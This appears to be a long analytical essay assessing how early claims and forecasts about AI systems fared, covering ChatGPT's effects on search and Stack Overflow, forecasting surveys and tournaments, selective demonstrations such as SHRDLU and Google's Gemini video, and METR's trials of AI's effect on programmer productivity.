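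This is strong evidence against the idea that ChatGPT caused mass unemployment in its first two years, but it leaves open the possibility Roose raised. We can infer little from it about later years, because models have since begun to carry out long tasks by themselves. Danish employers also may not behave like others, and payroll records can miss lost work. The founder of the jigsaw puzzle company didn't dismiss a copywriter, but without ChatGPT he might have hired one or written the text himself, and payroll records wouldn't show which.

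A modest forecast held up better than the extreme ones. Around the end of 2022, Brian Chen of the *New York Times* predicted that many tools people already used at work would start to include automatic writing in 2023, and that there would be no flood of separate AI apps. VentureBeat reports a wave of chatbot-powered productivity software in March 2023.

### Google and Stack Overflow

On December 6, 2022, the *New York Post* reported a suggestion that ChatGPT "could eliminate Google within 2 years." In Haque and colleagues' sample, some users had already called it a "#googlekiller", while others warned against trusting its answers without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought replacing Google's search results with a language model could make misinformation much worse.

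On December 14, 2022, *The Verge* reported that Google would not launch a rival to ChatGPT because of the risk to its reputation. By February 2023 Google had presented one, called Bard, at about the same time as Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. ChatGPT had therefore changed Google's plans within ten weeks of its release.

Google was still the dominant search engine when the two years ended in December 2024, and its revenue from search advertising grew in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The *Post*'s headline said only that ChatGPT "could" eliminate Google, but as a forecast it failed. People who expected a chatbot to answer questions they used to type into a search engine were right. The mistake was to assume that Google would not adapt, since it now answers many of those questions the same way itself.

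Stack Overflow was much more vulnerable. Haque and colleagues suggested in December 2022 that ChatGPT might threaten knowledge-sharing sites such as Stack Overflow, Quora and Wikipedia. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tested this in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024) by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen sharply relative to all of these. The comparison matters because posting on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT appeared.

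The moderators had banned ChatGPT because its answers were too often wrong, and they were right about the answers. But the ban could only stop people from posting them, and programmers could still ask ChatGPT their questions directly. A programmer who can test the reply at once may not mind that it is sometimes wrong.

### Dated claims and verdicts

| Date | Claim | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
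| November 2022 | ChatGPT will have 10,000 to 50,000 users (most guesses in a staff poll, reported later) | Adoption | Failed |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT writes convincing text without regard for truth (Narayanan and Kapoor; Malik) | Performance | Held |
| December 2022 | Too few of ChatGPT's answers are correct for Stack Overflow (its moderators) | Performance | Held |
| December 2022 | The next version will make fewer errors and be more persuasive (Malik) | Successors | Held on errors; persuasiveness is harder to measure |
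| December 2022 | It is far from obvious that people will soon use chatbots in everyday life (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Adoption | Failed, though they expressed it only as a doubt |
| December 2022 | The college essay is dead (Marche) | Education | Failed as worded; the homework essay is weaker proof of skill |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT could be the beginning of the end of white-collar work (Roose) | Jobs | Still open |
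| December 2022 | ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years (*New York Post*) | Search | Failed |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT may threaten sites such as Stack Overflow (Haque and colleagues) | Adoption | Held for Stack Overflow |
| December 2022 | Symbols mean nothing to a computer (Malik) | Understanding | Still open |
| January 2023 | ChatGPT is not particularly innovative (LeCun) | The technology | Held |
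| February 2023 | ChatGPT is a blurry copy of the web (Chiang) | How the system works | Partly held; it explains false details but not the abilities of successors |
| February 2023 | ChatGPT disrupts teaching less than one might think (ACOUP) | Education | Still open; the claim sets no measure |
| March 2023 | Programs of this kind cannot explain or rule out the impossible (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull) | The approach | Failed, on the evidence of mathematics |

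## Which kinds of early claims held up?

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, people described its behavior well but predicted its effects badly. The table below compares that result with the other four cases. Each cell gives a verdict on one prominent claim, and in some cells choosing a different claim would change the verdict. For example, Gwern was right that much larger models would be worth building, but the claim that intelligence is just simple networks at a large enough scale is still open.

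| Kind of claim | ELIZA | Expert systems | Watson | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw it do | Held: some users took it for a person | Held: MYCIN compared well with specialists on meningitis drugs | Held: it answered broad questions in real time | Held: it often failed simple everyday stories | Held: it wrote convincing text with errors in it |
| How it works, or whether it understands | Held: it rearranges the user's own words | None scored | Open: it doesn't know it won | Open: it learns only correlations between words | Partly held: it is a blurry copy of the web |
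| What it cannot do | Held: draw conclusions from a conversation | Partly held: become a true expert | Held: get past the surface of language | Held: interpret the world reliably | Held: be trusted with anything important |
| Transfer to another task | Open: treating patients | Partly held: matching experts at complex tasks | Failed: settling on a diagnosis | None scored | Failed: recognizing machine-written text |
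| Spread and effects | Held: quarrels over its intelligence would distract from research | Failed: AI sales of $4.2 billion in 1990 | Partly held at most: products within two years | Failed: an arms race is unlikely | Mixed: held for Stack Overflow, failed for Google |
| The approach behind it | Held: better conversation needs a better program | Partly held: a few hundred rules are enough | Open: a larger Watson would not be humanlike | Held: much larger models will be worth building | Failed: such programs cannot explain |

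### Kind by kind

Reports of what a system did held up in all five cases, but modest reports are hard to get wrong. They can still fail when someone has to decide what counts. The Computer Museum reported that there were already several hundred expert systems in industry, but that number was probably not reached until a few years later. Alexander thought an image model had passed three of the five prompts in his bet, but professional raters judged that it had passed only one.

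Claims about how a system works held up best when the person making them could inspect the program, as Weizenbaum could. The best-known claims about Watson and GPT-3 are about whether those systems understand language, and they remain unresolved because people disagree about what would settle them. Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a compressed image was easier to evaluate because he described what would count against it.

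Early claims about what a system could not do held up for the system itself in four of the five cases, and partly held up in the fifth, expert systems. The Dreyfus brothers doubted that a rule-based program could ever be an expert, while Hayes-Roth told businesses that such programs already were. Both claims partly held up, because rule-based programs reached expert level at some narrow tasks but not at others.

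Claims that a system cannot do something usually fail when people apply them to its successors. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) calls this "probably true at the time" but no longer true. AI agents then held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the contest ranks people and programs on the same questions. Sometimes a claim weakens without any new model, as when better prompts closed half of GPT-3's gap on a word-meaning test.

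No transfer claim in the table fully held up. The Watson team came closest, successfully adapting its method to a second set of quiz questions after weeks of work. MYCIN's engine also worked for other subjects, but people had to supply new rules for each one. The pattern depends heavily on Watson, though, because nobody ran a trial of ELIZA as a therapist, and the evidence against ChatGPT as a detector of machine-written text comes mostly from a separate tool that OpenAI withdrew.

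In the five cases, forecasts of effects were wrong about extent more often than about timing, which gives only weak support to the common view that such forecasts get the direction right and the timing wrong. The homework essay lost value as evidence of skill but did not disappear, and chatbots changed search but did not eliminate Google. Some forecasts got the direction wrong, including Gwern's on the arms race and the guess by most of OpenAI's staff that ChatGPT would be a minor release. Drew McDermott's 1984 scenario for an AI winter had the timing nearly right, but he had called it unlikely.

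Makers' cautions held up better than sales claims. Ferrucci said Watson had only scratched the surface of language while IBM was describing confident diagnoses, and the Xerox researchers recommended expert systems for mundane work while Hayes-Roth was selling them for complex tasks. But the split between cautious makers and boastful employers had exceptions. Ferrucci's own team expected Watson's design to work well beyond the quiz, and OpenAI's chief executive warned people not to rely on ChatGPT. Warnings are also more likely than promises to prove right, so makers deserve less credit for theirs than the verdicts suggest.

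### Experts and the public, enthusiasts and skeptics

Early claims held up better when they came from people who understood the system itself. The account of ELIZA by Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, held up in full, while the psychiatrists who wanted to use it on patients knew a great deal about therapy but little about the program. Weizenbaum's secretary, who is usually cited as an example of the gullible public, made no claim about ELIZA. A researcher in language processing assessed Watson more accurately than a technology analyst did. For expert systems, the early record contains too few views from the general public to compare with those of experts.

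Experts, such as nostalgebraist on GPT-3 and Narayanan and Kapoor on ChatGPT, did worse at predicting what people would want. Members of the public started using ChatGPT, but as far as the record shows, they hadn't predicted this any better than the experts.

Skeptics were closer to the truth than enthusiasts about ELIZA as a therapist and Watson as a doctor. They were also right about the commercial prospects of expert systems, but too dismissive if they thought the programs didn't work. With GPT-3 and ChatGPT, skeptics described the current system accurately, while enthusiasts were better at predicting its successors. This is probably because GPT-3's approach kept improving as companies spent more on it, so many of the failures critics had found went away. Nobody got similar results by adding rules to MYCIN. Still, two systems from the same company and the same line of research are a weak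 basis for expecting enthusiasts to be right next time.

### Why five cases give no error rate

All five systems are famous, and they were chosen after their outcomes were known. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 transfer claims hold and 40 fail, and that ten of the failures are spectacular. A historian who studied only those ten would conclude that every transfer claim fails.

Famous failed predictions can also be misquoted. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that Minsky had denied saying it, and that the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". People still often cite the quotation to argue that AI researchers always promise too much.

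Calculating an error rate requires a collection of claims gathered by a fixed rule rather than picked for being memorable. Several such collections of AI forecasts exist, but each has its own gaps.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for AI with human-level abilities. The predicted dates were spread over many decades, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still pending. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the dates looked little better than random guesses.

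The database is less varied than its size suggests. It came from a search by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from a collection that came from the same search, and about 70% of them were from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. A search that started with other people might have found different predicted dates.

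A 1972 survey avoids part of this problem because 67 British and American computer scientists were asked the same question. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. Both periods had passed by 2022, so a majority of the sample expected human-level AI too soon.

Armstrong and colleagues have a good explanation for the poor record. Research on expert judgment suggests that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Lee may have judged Watson's performance so well because researchers who test question-answering programs for a living regularly find out whether their judgments were right.

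Credentials did not predict accuracy in two of the older cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, were as qualified as anyone. They hoped that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts, but the problems took decades. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly identified ambiguity and context as serious obstacles for the programs of the time. He was wrong about their successors, though, when he suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

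Muehlhauser also read the 1965 report, found it impressive, and thought it would probably have been persuasive at the time. But he admitted that nobody can now read it without knowing what happened next.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess as many as they could, in random order. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were unclassifiable. That is a respectable result for detailed predictions made ten years ahead. A review commissioned by Kurzweil found 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 94%. The gap between the two results is a strong reason to distrust any forecaster's scoring of their own predictions, whether they are an optimist or a pessimist.

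### Dates for particular tasks

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple computer programs. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were.

Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Giving a 10% chance to something that happens scores 0.9² = 0.81, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.2 times as long (0.25) or had divided every estimate by 1.2 (0.24).

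So the researchers judged the overall pace well, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) were achieved, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that figure in 2016. Levermore judges the forecasts more favorably, partly because shuffling them among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. The scoring also rounded many probabilities down, which probably hurt the researchers' score. Language and programming advanced faster than they expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

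AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had taken only months to reach milestones that the surveyed researchers had expected to take years, such as writing a good high-school history essay. Levermore had marked this task as not yet achieved in early 2023, so careful judges can disagree even about a short list of tasks.

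In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare that survey with a larger one from October 2023, which had 2,778 participants. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey came after a year of ChatGPT, so part of the 13-year shift was probably a reaction to a system the researchers had now used.

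The wording of the question mattered even more. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. Grace and colleagues accept that these differences are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

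### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

In mid-2021, superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong records, predicted that by June 2022 the best model would solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set from high-school competitions. According to Planned Obsolescence, it solved 50%. The forecasters also predicted a score of 57% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the actual score was 68%.

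The following year, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament scores the 38 questions settled since. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

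These people greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

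The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results from 339 experts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. They gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a result was about 2054.

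AI repeatedly progressed faster than forecasters expected. A single surprise would prove little, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

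Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the general public and superforecasters were furthest behind events, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, having argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but is frank about personal forecasting errors, such as expecting AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, when it reached 94% by September.

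Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 settled questions from forecasts that began in 2019 and found that when a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. Results fell below the forecasters' 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, although well-calibrated forecasts should have four times as many results between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

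### How far the collections match the table

Like the table, the collections show that abilities are easier to predict than effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They also came close on most of the other tests of ability. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem, and only about 0.6% did. Forecasts of little change have done better so far. Most of LEAP's forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that they were right.

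In the table, the best-known mistakes about expert systems and Watson came from expecting too much, whereas in the collections, forecasters since 2021 have mostly expected too little. This is partly because they were predicting different things. IBM overestimated how useful Watson would be in a hospital, while the superforecasters underestimated scores on tests. A system can score higher on a test than anyone forecast and still be less useful in a hospital than expected. The period matters too, since many AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s also expected too much of future abilities. Someone who discounted every bold forecast because of their mistakes would have been badly wrong about mathematics in 2026.

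Forecasting a milestone also differs from forming a first impression. A forecaster guesses when a future system will do a given task, while someone trying ChatGPT in December 2022 had the system at hand and needed to work out what it could do. A researcher could have been years off in predicting such a program and still have described it accurately after an afternoon's use. Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another, either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks.

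First impressions are also harder to collect than forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score, even though the forecasters were trying to predict something, which most people reacting to a new program are not. To get an error rate for first impressions, researchers would have to gather reactions to many systems, including obscure ones, before looking up what became of the systems.

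## Why does a good demonstration lead people to expect too much?

A demonstration, like a list of famous cases, is a biased sample because someone chose what to show. People also judge a machine's abilities as they would a person's, treat a first success as progress toward the final goal, and misjudge how much a system has helped them, even after many hours of use.

### The best of twenty attempts

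Suppose a system succeeds at a task one time in ten and its makers try it 20 times. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the makers have about an 88% chance of at least one success to show. A film of that success would be genuine, but viewers would learn very little from it about how often the system works.

Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one that succeeds 90% of the time or a poor one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the makers tried it only once and it worked, the viewer should be 90% sure that it is the good one. If they tried it 20 times and showed the best attempt, a good system would almost certainly have given them at least one success, but a poor one would have had an 88% chance of doing so too. The viewer's confidence that the system is good should then rise only from 50% to 53%.

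The same arithmetic applies to critics. A system that is right nine times in ten has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, and a critic can publish that failure, much as Marcus and Davis kept the prompts that had caused errors in a game running on GPT-3. If thousands of people try a new program and each posts only the most striking result, the public sees an unrepresentative selection, even though nobody cheated and no one person chose it.

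One of the most admired demonstrations in the history of AI was a conversation with SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis. SHRDLU simulated a table of colored blocks and a robot arm, and the user typed commands and questions in English. Communications of the ACM recounts that the program could determine whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the object underneath it. SHRDLU also answered questions about its own actions. Students of AI read extracts from the conversation for decades.

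In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said he had "very carefully worked through" the dialogue line by line. The program would probably have handled a new question if it was close enough to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it good enough for other people to use. He said the pressure at the time was to produce something you could demo.

Like Weizenbaum's edited ELIZA transcript, the printed conversation with SHRDLU shows what the program could do when everything went well. It includes some stumbles, such as when the user has to clarify which pyramid they mean or define the word "steeple". A reader could easily take these as signs that nobody had prepared the conversation.

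Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model misled people by leaving out the help the model had received. In it, a person talks, holds up objects and performs a trick, and Gemini seems to watch and reply at once. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Gemini had received still images and typed prompts instead.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Gemini received |
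|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out what the duck is made of after the person squeezes it | A still image, and a typed message that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a ball under moving cups | The ball's starting place, still images of each swap, and two worked examples |
| World map | Gemini invents a game of guessing the country | The rules of the game, with examples of a right and a wrong guess |

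Google had published most of this itself. On December 6, Chen (2023) set out the prompts in *How it's Made* and admitted that Gemini wouldn't always get the cup trick right, since swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real. The responses may well have been real, but viewers credited Gemini with inventing a game when it had been following instructions.

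According to 9to5Google (2024), Google's May 2024 demonstration of Project Astra, an assistant that talks about what a phone's camera sees, was filmed in a single take and in real time. A single take rules out editing, but viewers can't tell how many takes Google filmed. A year later, Pichai (2025) announced in *Google I/O 2025* that Astra's camera features were available to all Android users. The public could then have roughly the kind of conversation that Google's Gemini video had seemed to show about a year and a half earlier. This doesn't excuse the video, which was about the Gemini of 2023, but anyone who concluded from the scandal that such conversations were a long way off was also wrong.

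### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first. When a person does something hard, that is good evidence that they can do many easier things. This inference is less reliable for machines, which acquire their abilities differently and may lack the easier ones. Watson, for example, beat two *Jeopardy!* champions but answered "Toronto" to a clue about U.S. cities.

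Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people draw such inferences. They took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to puzzles meant to be hard for language models. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

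Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't lead people to change their estimates, so the researchers steered the survey toward pairs that were more likely to do so. They then trained a small language model called BERT to predict when people would change their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. If that is accurate, people who watch a demo with the failures left out miss the evidence most likely to change their expectations.

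In the last step, the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of human participants to compare eight language models. If b is a person's confidence that a model will get a question right, the score for that question is:

b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model for any question it is more than 50% likely to get right, while an α of 99 suits someone who insists on 99%. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when α was 1, at 0.569. When α was 99, it had the worst, at 0.379, and the far smaller Alpaca had the best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for questions the models get wrong.

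The gap between the best and worst scores at the strict setting was only 0.013. The researchers also divided each model's score by the highest score possible given its mistakes, so GPT-4 got no credit for making fewer mistakes. People were slightly worse at telling where GPT-4 would fail, but they might still have been harmed less by using it than by using Alpaca.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a related study in *Nature* the same year, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared older and newer models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and asked people how hard the questions were. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, so people have some basis for using their own sense of difficulty to predict what a model can do. But the newer models still made mistakes on easy questions, and people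 could not safely stop checking at any level of difficulty. Where older models had often avoided answering, the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, which the people checking them frequently missed.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and some of the gaps, such as the one in simple addition, have closed. Newer models also do not always answer more readily. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, refused many times.

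Strong test results still don't guarantee good performance at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the successor of the model that solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Most employers would expect a person who could solve those problems to cope with the rest of the job.

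### A first step and a trend

Researchers also expected SHRDLU's techniques to lead to programs that understood language in general, as IBM later expected Watson, a quiz-show machine, to lead to a medical adviser. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. Hubert Dreyfus took up the argument and returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), where he wrote that climbing a hill does not assure anyone of reaching the sky by continuing. Early progress can be real even when the method behind it cannot reach the final goal.

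In 1960 Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, gave the example of a child who is looking for a toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so the pen must be a playpen. To translate the sentence, a program needs information about the sizes of things, which a larger dictionary or better grammar rules wouldn't supply. A program that translated simpler sentences well might therefore be no closer to translating this one.

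Bar-Hillel also claimed that no imaginable program would get the sentence right, but language models now do so easily. The early successes were poor evidence of what would follow, as he argued, but he was wrong to conclude that the goal was out of reach.

Demonstrations also tend to show short tasks, which makes a program seem closer to handling long ones than it is. Suppose that a program gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that any error spoils the job. It will look nearly perfect in a one-step demo but will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To finish that job 95% of the time, it would need to cut its error rate per step nearly twentyfold, from 5% to about 0.26%. This calculation can be too pessimistic, in part because a program that can notice and repair its own mistakes doesn't need to be so accurate.

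Language models are the best counterexample to Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, because people who expected steady progress to continue made good forecasts. In 2020, Gwern predicted that larger models would be worth building, based on a curve measured across models of many sizes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a simple extrapolation of the current trend did at least as well as the typical superforecaster.

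Gwern had a series of measurements, while the people impressed by SHRDLU had one success, from which they couldn't tell whether progress was speeding up or about to stop. A series at least shows whether progress has slowed so far. It can't rule out an obstacle ahead, so Dreyfus's warning still applies, but less strongly.

A trend is also only as reliable as its measurements. METR, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a widely cited graph of how long a software task AI models can complete, measured by the time people need for it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph's design isn't good enough to justify how much people rely on it. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

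Extending a trend can also produce a forecast that is too low if progress speeds up. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

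Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. It's unclear whether progress on those tasks will carry over to messier work, which is the kind of question Dreyfus was asking.

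### Misjudging one's own experience

A trial by METR suggests that even using a system yourself may not correct the expectations raised by other people's demos.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

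The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also free not to use it. The researchers measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, working from a description of the study, forecast savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

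The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times they later recorded, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they weren't poor judges of time in general. They reported the time for each task themselves, and those times were longer when they used AI, yet they still thought it had made them faster.

The trial doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so programmers have nothing to compare a finished task with. Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

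Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects contributed to the slowdown. They warned that AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. With only 16 people, the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from a 2% slowdown to a 39% one.

One participant raised two further objections in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The participant had held back important or daunting tasks in case they had to be done without AI, and had left out large, open-ended work on which AI might have helped more. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

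Both objections are good reasons not to treat 19% as the effect of AI on programming. They weaken the finding about misjudgment less, because the programmers estimated the effect on the same tasks the researchers measured, and an unusual sample would have affected both numbers.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them, however. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, in which freelance programmers wrote a small, self-contained program. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Together, the two trials suggest that people are bad at judging how AI affects their speed, but not that they always exaggerate the benefit.

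Across the wider literature, reported gains tend to be larger than measured ones. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, finds stronger positive effects in studies of what people perceive than in objective measurements. *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest results, with reports from users and vendors at the top. It goes too far in attributing the difference between Anthropic's survey of its own staff and METR's trial to the method of measurement alone, because the two studies also looked at different people doing different work.

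METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, but thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026 and that the trial understated the effect.

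The trial had problems because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks, according to METR (2026). One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes the cases in which AI helps most. Another programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

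The refusals don't prove that AI was saving them time, because the programmers in the first trial also thought it was helping them when it wasn't. But someone who expects a task to take 20 hours without AI and two with it is probably right that AI saves some time.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. By their median estimates, AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but may not matter much to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and it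 judged that both had exaggerated.

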